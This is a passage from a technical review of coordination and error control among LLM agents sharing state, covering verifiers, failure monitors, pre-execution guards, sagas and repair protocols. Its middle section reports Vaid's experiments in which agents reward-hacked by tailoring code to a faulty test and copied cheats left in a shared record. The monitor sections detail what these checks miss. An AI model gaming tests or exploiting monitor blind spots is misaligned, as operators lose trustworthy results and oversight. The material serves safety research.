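The verifier's speed determines how far the later steps can run ahead. If it takes 12 seconds and the next three steps take 5, 4 and 6 seconds, only the first two can finish in that time. The expected wasted work is (1 − m) × C, where m is the probability that the verifier leaves the result unchanged and C is the work done in the steps that ran ahead, including their own verification. With m = 0.8, the system wastes a fifth of that work on average. In tests by Ro and colleagues, m was commonly above 0.6 to 0.8 for instructions, code and mathematics,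 but some verifiers left only 10% to 13% of results unchanged on tool-use tasks. Running ahead shortened the average time to a fully verified result by 22% to 49%, depending on the benchmark.

Rollback works because the system can discard provisional text. In the warehouse example, the sales agent could draft its e-mail using a provisional stock figure, but would have to wait for the verdict before sending it.

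### How far an error spreads

A wrong result doesn't always harm the work that follows. Ro and colleagues inserted faults into single steps of more than 100 workflows by altering a step's instructions, removing some of its context or replacing its output. They collected over 15,000 traces. Faults in the last step did the most damage to the final answer, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle did the least, because later steps often corrected them.

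Steps that combined many inputs were especially vulnerable, but the number of later steps that used a faulty output made little or no difference. So it seems no worse for three agents to read a wrong stock figure than for one.

But Ro and colleagues measured only the accuracy of a single final answer. In the warehouse, the three agents do separate damage, and no later step combines their work and corrects it. The e-mail resembles the last step in Ro and colleagues' workflows, since no agent comes after it to catch the error. Agents also need a reason to doubt what they read. A later agent may notice a gap in an argument, but a stock figure of 20 looks ordinary and gives it no such reason.

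### Detection delay

Detection delay is the time from when a wrong result is committed to when the system acts on an alarm. It includes any wait before the judge starts, the judge's working time and the time needed to block or correct the result. If the judge runs only at the end of a job, the delay also includes the rest of the job after the commit.

A simple model shows how the delay affects the damage. Suppose other agents read a record at random moments, at an average rate of λ reads per second, and the detection delay is D seconds. Then

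expected number of wrong reads = λD

chance that nobody reads the wrong value = e^(−λD)

Three reads in 12 seconds give a rate of 0.25 per second. At that rate, the results for different delays are:

| Detection delay | Expected wrong reads | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 12 s | 3 | 5% |
| 6 s | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1 s | 0.25 | 78% |
| 0 s | 0 | 100% |

A faster judge therefore helps a lot, but only a check before the commit guarantees that no agent reads the wrong value. Real reads may come in bursts, for example if several agents start work whenever the record changes, and then even a one-second delay could be too long.

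Several monitors from 2026 raise alarms during a run to try to shorten the delay. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that a diagnosis after the run comes too late to intervene, and that agents may by then have caused irreversible side effects. Their auditor is a small language model that reads the record after every step and either lets the run continue or raises an alarm. They trained it to find the "decisive error", the earliest step at which a correction could still have led to success.

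On runs held out from training, the auditor identified the exact faulty step in 59.5% of failed runs and raised false alarms in 2.4% of good ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most accurate general-purpose model tested, identified 54.0% but raised false alarms in 43.2% of good runs. When the auditor detected a failed run, the step it identified was on average 0.59 steps away from the right one. This distance measures how accurately the auditor locates an error, not how soon it raises the alarm, because it can identify an earlier step when it raises the alarm.

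This auditor reads each action together with its result, so even an immediate alarm comes after the faulty step. If step 7 sent the e-mail, an alarm at that step can prevent step 8, but the e-mail has already been sent.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to warn earlier by predicting that a run will fail. A small neural network, trained on the outcomes of past runs, updates its estimate of the risk after every step and raises an alarm when the estimate passes a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would trigger a false alarm. They also chose whether the network should predict failure within a fixed number of steps or over the rest of the run.

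| Tasks | Prediction covers | Failed runs with an alarm | Successful runs with an alarm | Share of the run left at the first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 3 steps | 99.7% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| Customer service | Whole run | 87.8% | 10.8% | 55.3% |
| Websites | 3 steps | 51.4% | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| Websites | Whole run | 65.7% | 9.1% | 40.1% |
| Command line | 3 steps | 96.4% | 9.5% | 22.4% |
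| Command line | Whole run | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.3% |

The last column averages over all failed runs, counting missed failures as zero. The customer-service runs averaged 15.5 steps, so the warning came roughly two and a half steps before the end with the short prediction and eight and a half with the long one. A simple statistical method that Huang and colleagues used for comparison caught every failed run on three of their four benchmarks, but with only 4% to 8% of the run left, which is too late to be of much use.

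These warning times cover the period from the alarm to the end of the run, so they don't include the detection delay, which is the time from the error to the alarm. If an agent writes the wrong stock figure at the second step and the alarm comes halfway through the run, other agents have already had several steps to use that figure.

One of the checks in Dubey (2026), *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tests whether each tool result has a form that the tool can return. In 215 of the 218 runs it flagged, the alarm came within one step of the failure's start, and the check raised no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs. However, it caught only 46% of the runs in which Dubey had corrupted the agent's information, 44% of those in which the agent was stuck in a loop, and none of the other types of planted failure.

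Dubey also built a broader monitor that learns what healthy runs look like from the agents' text, tool calls and similar data. In one test, it caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms in 11 of 63 healthy runs (17%). Fixed rules that recalculated each run's total from its tool results and compared it with the total the agent stated caught 60% of the same failures with no false alarms. But an agent usually states its total at the end of a run, so these more precise checks usually can't be made until then.

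Many runs end so soon after an error that a monitor has almost no time to detect it. When Dubey applied the broad monitor to the runs collected for *AgentForesight*, 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the error, and the monitor detected none of these failures. It caught 51% of the failures in runs that continued for at least nine steps after the error, but these made up only 7% of all failed runs.

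A monitor of this kind wouldn't help in the warehouse, however fast it ran. Dubey points out that a wrong but plausible number looks normal in the data the monitor uses. To find the error, the system has to compare the stock record with something else, such as the two allocations that add up to 90.

### Agents that have already read the error

A correct verdict doesn't by itself change work that an agent has based on wrong data. *S-Bus* tested a version of its software that updated the log of what an agent had read but didn't make the agent write its text again. The final text was as corrupt as it was without the update.

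*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what happens when agents can still see work that a check has rejected. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. They were told not to tailor code to particular tests and to report tasks they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated by tailoring their code to pass the faulty test.

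In one experiment, an AI reviewer judged each submission before the next agent saw it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the team's shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat there (34%) then cheated too.

Vaid describes no comparison group for this experiment, so it is uncertain how many of the 59 cheated because of what they saw. In another experiment, only 4 of 68 agents cheated when the record was empty. That number rose to 30 of 68 when agents working alone were told that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. If the agents in the reviewer experiment had similar instructions, many might have cheated anyway.

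Clearer evidence comes from an experiment that showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. When the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% still copied it. These agents could read the correction before they submitted anything, but it failed because the cheat was still there to copy.

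Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The "accepted" label may act as permission, which would explain why reversing it helped. Agents can also learn a working method from the cheat, and they can still see that method after the cheat is rejected. This suggests a system should keep rejected work out of the shared record, as a staging area does, though Vaid hasn't tested whether that stops the copying.

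The effect of reading a cheat lasted into the next task. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat received a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% versus 32%. So replacing an agent can remove much of the influence of what it has read, provided that the agent hasn't acted on it yet.

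Delay also mattered in larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each, along with 64 agents that always submitted honest code. The other 191 agents could see the latest code from six neighbours, without any labels. In networks without warnings, 11% of these agents (about 21) cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% (about 57) did three rounds later. A judge that took three rounds longer would therefore have faced nearly three times as many cheats.

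Warnings from the honest agents kept the share at 12%. In smaller teams, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the same warning accompanied an unlabelled cheat. Vaid concludes that warnings should reach a team before the system accepts the work. The experiment varied the label, not the timing of the warning, so it supports this advice only indirectly.

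Most of these experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, and the results differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Copying a cheat breaks an explicit rule, so a better-trained model can refuse. But the sales agent that reads a stock of 20 breaks no rule by promising 15 units, so better training gives it no reason to refuse.

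## What do checks before execution get wrong?

Checks before execution raise false alarms when they flag changes that don't affect the action. They miss conflicts when a harmful change comes just after the check, when the check doesn't include the relevant condition, or when the agent relied on something the check didn't record. They also can't detect failures that appear only in the action's result.

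### Changes that make no difference

Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, describe an agent that proposes a refund of £80 and waits for approval. The agent has read that the order arrived, that the product was defective, that nobody has refunded it yet and that refunds of up to £100 are allowed. During the wait, any of these things could happen:

| Change | Is the refund still justified? |
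|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Yes, though the agent should use the new name |
| The limit falls from £100 to £90 | Yes |
| The limit falls from £100 to £50 | No |
| Another worker issues the refund | No |
| The record now lists the product as not defective | No, though the agent can reconsider the case |

A version check stops the refund in all five cases because each change updates the version number of something the agent has read, but two of the five stops are false alarms.

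Lyu, Ren and colleagues built a program called ATR that stores the conditions behind a pending action and rechecks only those that a change could affect. They compared it with a version check in 210,000 runs. The version check made the agent plan again after all 84,000 harmless changes, while ATR raised no false alarms and missed no harmful change. But the runs repeated only 15 different cases, and the researchers used the same rules to write the conditions and the right answers. ATR's perfect score therefore means that it applies its rules correctly, but the runs didn't test whether a company could write down all the rules it needs.

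Zheng and colleagues ran a broader test, ShiftGuard, on a real PostgreSQL database. It used their sixteen operations, which cover job scheduling, data pipelines, storage and user accounts. While an action was pending, a second program changed the data. Each change that made the action unsafe was paired with a harmless one, like the failed validation and the new audit counter in the earlier snapshot example.

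The harmful changes imitated five common faults: the agent read an outdated copy, an earlier write was not yet visible, a request timed out after taking effect, a request succeeded only in part, and someone changed the policy while the agent was planning. Each guard was tested on 3,520 scripted attempts, of which 1,600 involved a harmful change, 1,600 a harmless change and 320 no change.

| Guard | Blocked after a harmful change | Blocked after a harmless change | Safe completions, all attempts |
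|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Against any change in the system | 100% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version | 100% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Predicate | 100% | 0% | 74.4% |

The version guard blocked the action after each of the 1,280 harmless changes to the record itself, but after none of the 320 harmless changes elsewhere. So 1,600 of its 2,880 alarms were real, a precision of 56%. If one change in twenty were harmful, its precision would be only about 6%.

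The completion rates understate the difference between the guards. Zheng and colleagues count an attempt as safely completed if the record ends up in the right state, even if the second program put it there. This happened in 700 of the attempts with a harmful change, where each guard had rightly blocked the agent. Excluding those 700, the predicate guard let the agent complete all 1,920 safe actions, the version guard 640, and the guard against any change 320.

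A row lock did even better on the official measure, with 89.8% safe completions and no unsafe writes, because it made the second program wait until the agent had finished. In this test, though, the agent held the lock only during a final check and the write, not while reasoning.

To test whether the results held for actions chosen by a language model, Zheng and colleagues saved 3,456 proposals from three small models and ran each one under every guard, so any difference in outcome came from the guard. The predicate guard again raised no false alarms, and the guards ranked in the same order by safe completions, at 34.1%, 41.7% and 73.3%. The models' stated confidence predicted unsafe actions about as well as a coin toss, since confidence can't reflect a change that the model wasn't shown.

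In a further test, changes also came at random moments, and the agents paused for 0.3 seconds before acting. With sixteen programs writing to the database and 70% of the changes harmless, agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts under the predicate guard and 33.5% under the version guard. They completed only 3.5% under the guard against any change, because even unrelated writes triggered it.

### Alarms on code that would have fitted together

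An exact safety condition is harder to write for code than for a snapshot. *Claim Plane* (2026) tests a check that decides, before two coding agents write anything, whether they may work in parallel or must take turns. The runs used paired programming tasks from CooperBench, described earlier, and included 45 on tasks labelled as conflicting and 45 on tasks labelled as clean.

The check made the agents take turns in all 45 conflicting runs, but also in 42 of the 45 clean ones. Its precision was 52%, barely above the 50% that random stops would achieve. In the conflicting runs, the combined work passed 27 times with the check, compared with 3 times when the agents worked in parallel. It also passed 27 times when the agents always took turns, so the improvement came from taking turns, and the check contributed almost nothing by choosing when. Acharya's simulated detector may have the same problem,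 since its precision of 27.9% was close to that of random stops.

Fewer false alarms do not guarantee a better result. A second version of the check stopped only 6 of the clean runs, but it missed 15 of the conflicts. Agents using it passed 15 of the conflicting runs and 5 of the clean ones, while agents with no check passed 18 of the clean runs.

Another approach is to compare the structure of two agents' code without running it. The detector in *The Specification Gap* (2026) does this with 75.0% precision and 62.9% recall. Precision was 43.5% when the agents had the most detailed instructions and 96.7% when they had the vaguest. With detailed instructions, many structural differences are harmless, because two agents can store data differently and still follow the agreed interface. The detector also misses real conflicts in code with matching structure, such as when both agents use a lookup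 table but give its entries different names.

### What a blocked agent does next

A blocked agent may simply try the same action again. Zheng and colleagues studied 1,839 blocks after harmful changes, where a retry was never safe, and varied the error message:

| Error message | Agents that tried again |
|---|---|
| The version has changed; here is a copy of the data, possibly outdated | 48.2% |
| The version has changed; here are the current data | 26.6% |
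| A safety condition has failed; here are the current data | 5.2% |
| This particular condition has failed; here is the current value | 1.6% |

The guard would also have blocked the repeated attempts, so the database was safe in every case. But a version guard doesn't test any safety condition, so it can't send the two most effective messages. As a result, its alarms are more often false, and the real ones help the agent less.

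An agent that does everything right can also be rejected repeatedly. In *S-Bus*, the software that checks agents' reads before they write to shared text, 85.6% of attempts collided when sixteen agents wrote to the same record. If each attempt has the same chance c of a collision, an agent succeeds within K attempts with probability 1 − cᴷ. With the software's default of five attempts, that probability is 54%, although the paper gives 47%. An agent would need 20 attempts for a 95% chance of success, and more if collisions come in bursts.

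### The gap between the check and the write

If a check is separate from the write, the condition it tested can change before the write happens. In one arm of the ShiftGuard test, the software read the record, tested the safety condition and then wrote without testing it again. Zheng and colleagues timed every change to fall between the test and the write. All 1,600 harmful changes led to unsafe writes, or 45.5% of the 3,520 attempts, the same number as with no check.

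The researchers created this worst case on purpose. When changes came at random moments, the same check allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, compared with 66.0% for agents with no check in one of these settings. Few changes fell between the check and the write because that gap lasted less than a millisecond, while the agents had paused for 300 milliseconds before acting.

The risk therefore depends on the length of the gap, by the same formula as for the detection delay. If harmful changes occur at random, once an hour on average, one falls within a one-millisecond gap in about one of every 3.6 million actions. If a person takes ten minutes to approve the action and nobody repeats the check afterwards, the chance is 15%.

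A check can also be out of date by the time of the write if the two happen in different systems. Zheng and colleagues tested a guard that asked a separate service for authorisation and then made the write conditional on everything except that authorisation. When someone withdrew permission between the two steps, the write always went through, so 9.1% of all attempts were unsafe.

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) shows how two agents can together exceed a limit without touching the same account. A team has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day. One agent wants to transfer 1 credit from Alice's account, and another wants to transfer 1 from Bob's. Both checks run before either transfer executes, so both use the total of 9 credits and allow the transfer, and the team ends up at 11. Comparing the accounts would not reveal the conflict, because the transfers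 share only the budget.

In a larger test, programs attempted 256 transfers from a budget that could cover 50. Peng and Wu used Cedar, a program that evaluates written policies, and gave it the current spending figure with each request. On average, about 81 transfers went through, because Cedar applied the policy correctly each time but to a figure that other transfers had already made out of date. When Peng and Wu protected the check and the transfer as a single unit, exactly 50 went through.

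The same tool can succeed or fail depending on where it keeps its data. In a simulated purchasing workflow, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit never exceeded the daily cost limit, because it checked and charged the cost in one step. But it checked team budgets and stock before the database recorded the purchase, and on average about 13 of the 72 purchases it allowed were based on outdated decisions.

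Repeating the check after a human approval catches changes made during the wait, but it can waste the approval. In another of Peng and Wu's tests, competing transfers used up the budget during the wait, and the second check rejected every transfer that had been sent to a person for approval. Reserving the money during the wait prevented all of these rejections, because it blocked competing transfers immediately and kept the budget available until the person answered.

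Gaps of this kind predate AI agents. In October 2025, one contributed to an outage of DynamoDB, a database service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS). Several copies of a program were updating the service's internet addresses, and one copy was slow. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, this copy had checked its plan for the update, but the check was out of date by the time it applied the plan. Another copy then found the old plan in use and deleted it, which removed all of the service's addresses in the region. The disruption lasted more than 14 hours, and DynamoDB itself returned errors for almost three, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

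Some early-warning systems are designed to warn about conflicts without blocking any action, so conflicts can still happen. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compares a detector that warns coding agents about conflicts with a planner that keeps conflicting tasks apart. Agents succeeded in one of nine scripted scenarios without coordination, in four with warnings and in all nine with the planner. Warnings worked as well as planning when one agent's work followed another's, but when agents worked at the same time, the warning came after the edit and made no difference. With 2 to 32 agents rewriting one file, there were as many conflicts with warnings as without any coordination.

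### Version numbers supplied by the agent

A version check can fail even when it runs as part of the write, if it uses the wrong version number. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the number in the agent's proposal, 4.9% of the replayed decisions led to unsafe writes. None did when the software used the number it had recorded during the agent's read.

The 4.9% is an average over three models, but only Phi-4-mini produced unsafe writes. It stated a wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-3B, reached 14.8% in a separate run and 31.7% when the researchers collected its proposals again. Two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, stayed at or below 1.1%. Today's leading models are much larger still and probably make this mistake rarely.

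### Conditions that nobody declared

A predicate guard tests only the conditions its developers have written. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, with 20 attempts each, and the predicate guard allowed every unsafe write:

| What happens before the write | Version guard | Predicate guard |
|---|---|---|
| The approval for a user's new role expires | Blocks | Misses |
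| A newer snapshot becomes the official one | Blocks | Misses |
| Another replacement of the same password or key begins | Blocks | Misses |
| A new job starts to use a file that the agent wants to delete | Misses | Misses |
| The last free workers go to other jobs before the agent assigns more to its own | Misses | Misses |

The researchers chose these hazards because the conditions didn't cover them, so the 100% miss rate isn't an estimate of how often predicates fail in practice. The version guard's three successes are more informative. It had no rule about approvals, newer snapshots or passwords, but it blocked the action because the record had changed. A team that replaces version checks with predicates therefore loses some protection against problems it hasn't thought of. Version checks also cause false alarms for the same reason, since they block the action after any change to the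 record, whether or not the change matters. In the last two cases, the change was in another table, so the record's version stayed the same and neither guard blocked the action.

An error in a declared condition can do as much damage as leaving the condition out. When Zheng and colleagues removed the policy condition, the predicate guard allowed the action after 20% of harmful changes. It also allowed the action after 20% of them when it used an outdated copy of the policy, and after 36% when it tested the right conditions on the wrong record. Removing the condition on data integrity made no difference, because the test for duplicate actions happened to catch the same cases.

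ATR also depends on a complete list of what each decision relies on. Lyu, Ren and colleagues randomly deleted the one link between a decision and a critical fact in 1%, 5% and 10% of unsafe cases. ATR missed the conflict in almost every case with a deleted link, allowing 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of all unsafe cases, respectively.

Adding the missing condition can also be harder than it looks. To stop the deletion of a file that a new job uses, Zheng and colleagues first extended the predicate to search the table of references. This worked if the job's reference was already in the table when the deletion began. It failed in all 100 attempts in which the two overlapped:

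1. The job's program locks the file's record and adds its reference, but hasn't committed yet.
2. The deletion starts, and the database gives it a view of the committed data, without the new reference.
3. The deletion waits for the lock.
4. The job's program commits and releases the lock.
5. The deletion continues with its earlier view, finds no reference and deletes the file.

The fix makes the deletion take the lock first, then use a new database command to search for references. This prevented all 100 unsafe deletions and added about 0.2 milliseconds. It works only if every program that adds a reference takes the same lock, including programs written by other people.

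Some conditions are difficult to express in a database. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a discussion of how agents share code, lists incompatible plans, outdated memories, duplicated subtasks and different interpretations of the user's goal. If two agents interpret "clean up the customer list" differently, one may delete customers the other has just contacted, even if both satisfy every declared condition.

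### Reads that the check cannot see

A system can check what an agent has read only if it records the agent's reads. In *S-Bus*, agents fetch shared text through ordinary web requests, and the software logs the name and version of every text they fetch. It rejects an agent's write if any text that agent fetched has since changed.

Suppose one agent is writing a program that moves data into a PostgreSQL database, as the shared design document specifies, when another agent changes the document to specify SQLite instead. The software rejects the first agent's program because the design document has a new version. Without this check, the agent would finish a program for the wrong database and no error would appear.

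The log doesn't include everything an agent uses. In 8,400 steps by agents based on GPT-4o-mini, 73.9% of the references to shared texts were to texts the agent hadn't fetched in the same step. The share ranged from 51% to 84% across projects. An agent typically fetches a text once and then relies on its conversation history.

The log still contains the text used in most of these reads, because it lasts for the whole session. If an agent fetches a text at step 5 and uses it from memory at step 12, the software still has the version from step 5 and can check whether the text has changed. Over whole sessions, the log contained 99.8% of the texts that agents reported using.

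These reports are unreliable, however. In a sample of 400 cases, a human annotator found that agents hadn't used 49% of the texts they claimed to have used, and a language model put the figure at 32%. These figures don't support the conclusion in *S-Bus* that the log covers less than 70% of genuine reads. If agents reported 1,000 reads, the log contained 998 of them, and only 510 were genuine, the log would still cover at least 508 of the 510 genuine reads, or more than 99%. Genuine reads that agents didn't report could lower this figure, but their number is unknown.

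If agents fetch many texts they don't use, a check before execution will reject their work when one of those texts changes, even though the change doesn't affect that work. Keeping fetched texts in the log for the whole session makes this more likely, because a text that mattered only at step 5 can still cause a rejection at step 12.

Some reads aren't logged. If an agent learns a fact from another system or from a colleague's message, the software has no record of which version of the fact the agent has. One experiment simulated this by giving an agent a frozen copy of the shared text while it submitted its work with the current version number. The version check accepted the work even though it was based on old information.

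### Collisions and contradictions

A check on reads and writes detects structural collisions, in which an agent writes based on data that have since changed. A collision is not the same as an incoherent result. In one *S-Bus* experiment, four agents planned the parts of a data pipeline, and each read the others' plans. Without the check, 590 of 639 writes (92%) relied on an outdated plan, compared with none of 638 with the check. The experiment didn't measure whether the finished plans fitted together better.

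Two other experiments did assess the results, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Arrangement | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent writes its own text | 300 of 300 coherent | 300 of 300 coherent |
| All agents write one shared text | 90 of 90 contradictory | 77 of 90 contradictory |

When each agent had its own text, the check made no difference to coherence as rated by the judge, which approved all 600 results. The writes that the check rejected may all have been false alarms as far as coherence is concerned, but the judge may also have been too lenient to detect a difference. Nobody compared its coherence verdicts with human ones.

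When the agents shared one text, the check made the result worse. Without it, each write replaced the previous one, so only a quarter of the contributions survived, but this loss also removed some of the contradictions. With the check, a rejected agent read the new version and added its contribution, so more contributions survived, including ones that contradicted each other. In a plan for an investment portfolio, for example, one agent might set the share of stocks at 65% and the next at 60%. The check would find no structural collision, because each write was based on the current version, but the plan would contradict itself.

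An agent with outdated information didn't necessarily make the results worse. In the experiment with the frozen copy, the judge found faults in 29.1% of the results, compared with 40.6% when all agents had current information. All four agents were writing the same text, and those with current information tended to propose the same repair. A check on versions can't detect such duplication, though agents based on a newer model might.

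### Failures that exist only in the result

A check before execution can use only the proposed action and the state before it. Before an agent restarts a failed job, a predicate guard can confirm that the job has failed and that policy allows a restart. However the condition is written, it can't determine whether the job will crash again or produce the wrong output, because that information doesn't exist until the job has run.

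The problem is common when several agents write code. *CodeCRDT* (2025) describes a system that automatically combines simultaneous edits to the same file, so no merge fails. A manual inspection of 60 of 600 runs still found what the paper calls semantic conflicts, such as two declarations of the same variable or a reference to something that no longer exists. The paper estimates their rate at 5–10%, but also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These figures can't all measure the same thing, because the overall rate can't be lower than the rates for both simple and complex tasks. An evaluator agent finds the conflicts afterwards by reading error messages from a program that checks the combined code.

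The build and semantic conflicts described by Xu and colleagues also appear only after the texts have merged without a textual conflict. Unlike a compiler, a judge agent can compare the program's behaviour with the request. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), the reviewing agent receives the task and another agent's changes, and can explore the code with those changes applied. Under one version of the prompt it judges whether the changes are correct, and under another it looks for bugs.

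A judge that runs after execution is also useful when an action's outcome is uncertain. A payment request may time out after the money has left the account, or a server may apply only half of a change. Lyu, Ren and colleagues state that ATR doesn't solve failures between an external action and its confirmation. A predicate can prevent a second payment if the first is already in the company's records. Otherwise, someone has to check with the bank, which a judge with access to the bank's records could do.

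In ShiftGuard, a program that examined the database after execution flagged all five undeclared hazards. This isn't further evidence for late checks, because the researchers gave the program rules about those hazards that they withheld from the predicate guard. The repaired deletion check shows that at least one of these rules also works before the write. A language model might notice without such a rule that a job still needs a deleted file, but ShiftGuard didn't test this.

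With a staging area, engineers can produce some of these results before the commit, for example by running the tests on a private copy of the merged code. They can't do this for an e-mail to a customer or a restart of a live server, because the result depends on how the outside world responds.

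## Can corrupted state be repaired after a late detection?

Agents and the software around them can often repair corrupted state after a late detection. To do this, they need a way to undo each harmful action, a record of which agents used the wrong data, and a way to hold back actions that can't be undone.

### The case for acting first

If repair is quick and easy, checking every action beforehand may be a mistake. Early checks make agents wait, and many of their alarms are about changes that make no difference. Some actions are also hard to judge in advance. An agent debugging a live server often has to change a setting to see what happens, and Lyu and colleagues point out that nobody can fork a live Kubernetes cluster to let the agent try the change in private. The alternative is to let agents act immediately, detect conflicts soon afterwards and undo only what was wrong.

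Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this argument in *GoEX*, where they held that people often find it easier to check the result of an action than a model's code or commands beforehand. Tasting a cake, for example, is probably a better way to judge it than reading the recipe. They accepted that the opposite may be true of an audit report, where the process matters more. They also warned that late feedback lets further work build on an error.

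The proposal therefore depends on two safeguards. The first is an undo for actions that can be reversed, which a developer or a language model supplies. The second, for actions without an undo, is to limit what the agent can access. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but still deny the agent access to their bank account.

GoEX offers two ways to undo a database change. A language model can write a command that reverses the change, which the software first tests on a small imitation of the database. Alternatively, the software can leave the transaction open until the user approves the result. Only the second option guarantees a correct undo, but it does so by checking the result before the commit, like the staging area described earlier. Patil and colleagues describe a design and don't measure how often the model's undo commands work.

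### Sagas

Database engineers faced the same problem. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, observed that the effects of a committed transaction can be changed only by a further transaction. For example, a company that has underpaid someone makes a second payment for the difference. Gray called this a compensating transaction and compared it to bookkeeping, where accountants add a correcting entry instead of erasing the wrong one.

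Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, used compensation to break up long transactions that kept shorter ones waiting. A saga is a sequence of steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ. Each step commits separately and has a compensation, C₁ for T₁ and so on. If the saga fails after step j, the system runs the compensations in reverse order, so the full sequence is

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

In the warehouse, a saga might allocate 50 units, book a lorry and charge the customer. If the charge fails, the system cancels the lorry booking and then returns the 50 units to stock.

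The compensation adds the returned units to the current stock figure rather than restoring the old one. Suppose the stock was 60, the saga took 50, and another agent then took 5 of the remaining 10. Writing 60 back into the record would erase the other agent's allocation. Adding 50 to the current figure of 5 gives the correct stock of 55.

A saga compensates only when a step fails, but in many conflicts between agents every step succeeds. Even when it does compensate, the system does not warn anyone who has already read the withdrawn result.

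### Sagas written by language models

In an ordinary saga, programmers write the steps and compensations in advance. This is difficult with agents, which often choose each step as they go. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) lets language models write both. For a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, the system creates agents to make the five bookings and others to cancel them if necessary. A validation agent checks the inputs before each booking and the result afterwards, for instance to keep the total under $5,000. If a check fails, the system cancels the affected bookings in reverse order and plans that part of the trip again.

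Chang and Geng's tests don't show whether SagaLLM repairs shared state. In March 2025, they compared it with four language models on four scheduling problems. In one problem, guests have to reach a wedding by 3:00, and an accident at 1:00 triples travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had a driver set out for the airport just after 1:00, although the driver had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM is designed to avoid such errors by keeping a permanent log of completed actions and changing only the rest of the plan.

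The log is a sensible idea, but Chang and Geng tested it only on scheduling problems, with no live records for agents to corrupt. They also report case studies instead of success rates. They write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, yet the plan they print from OpenAI's o1 gets everyone to the wedding by 2:40.

In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) compared SagaLLM with their own system, RAC, on problems where tools fail unexpectedly. They had to repair SagaLLM's published code to get it to run, so the results may partly reflect their repairs. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative, and finally runs the compensations in reverse order. Ordinary code controls this procedure, though a language model can help find the right compensation.

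| Problem | Agent with instructions to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | 3 of 3 runs | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight problem tests compensation most directly because the agent has to cancel the first two bookings. The runs in the table used Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the more advanced GPT-5.4, every system failed the flight problem in all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but they show that even a short rollback can fail.

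A repair system can also undo far too much. When Perera and colleagues removed SagaLLM's limits on tokens and planning rounds for the problem that included permanent failures, it replanned ten times and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. On a live system, each compensation would have made another change that other agents could read.

### Repair by the agents themselves

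In the canary case, no tool call failed, so a saga would have had no reason to compensate. CoAgent, the system built by Lyu and colleagues, instead tracks what each agent reads and writes. Its protocol works as follows for two agents, A and B:

1. Before the agents start, the software puts them in a fixed order, here A before B. The final state must match what they would have produced one after the other in that order.
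2. Each tool declares which objects it reads and changes. Before a reversible write, the tool saves whatever an undo would need, such as a copy of a database it is about to delete.
3. Each agent reads the values that fit its place in the order. B sees A's changes so far, but A doesn't see B's.
4. Writes take effect immediately.
5. If A changes something that B has already read, the software sends B a notice with the new value. B decides whether the change matters and repairs only the actions that depended on the old value.
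6. If A writes to an object after B has written to it, the writes are in the wrong order. The software undoes B's write and applies A's first, without asking a language model. It can skip this if B's write replaces the whole value anyway.
7. If B wants to use a tool that has no undo, it has to wait until A has committed.

Suppose B acts first in the warehouse and reduces the stock from 60 to 20. A still reads 60, because B comes later in the order. When A allocates its 50 units, the software undoes B's write, applies A's and notifies B that only 10 units remain. B can then reduce or drop its request, as it would have done if A had finished before B started.

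The fixed order also prevents endless repairs. Suppose x and y both start at 8, A has to set x to half of y, and B has to set y to half of x. If both agents received notices, A would set x to 4, B would set y to 2, A would change x to 1, and so on. When notices go only from A to B, A sets x to 4, B sets y to 2, and the agents stop.

In the canary case, the repair agent came first in the order. When it restored the image of the geo service, the software notified the other agent, which had copied the bad image into the canary. That agent rechecked the image and corrected the canary with one command, 6.4 seconds after the repair agent's write. The repair agent did not need to know about the canary, because in a serial run it would have finished before the canary existed.

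| Method | Time | Canary's final image |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Right |
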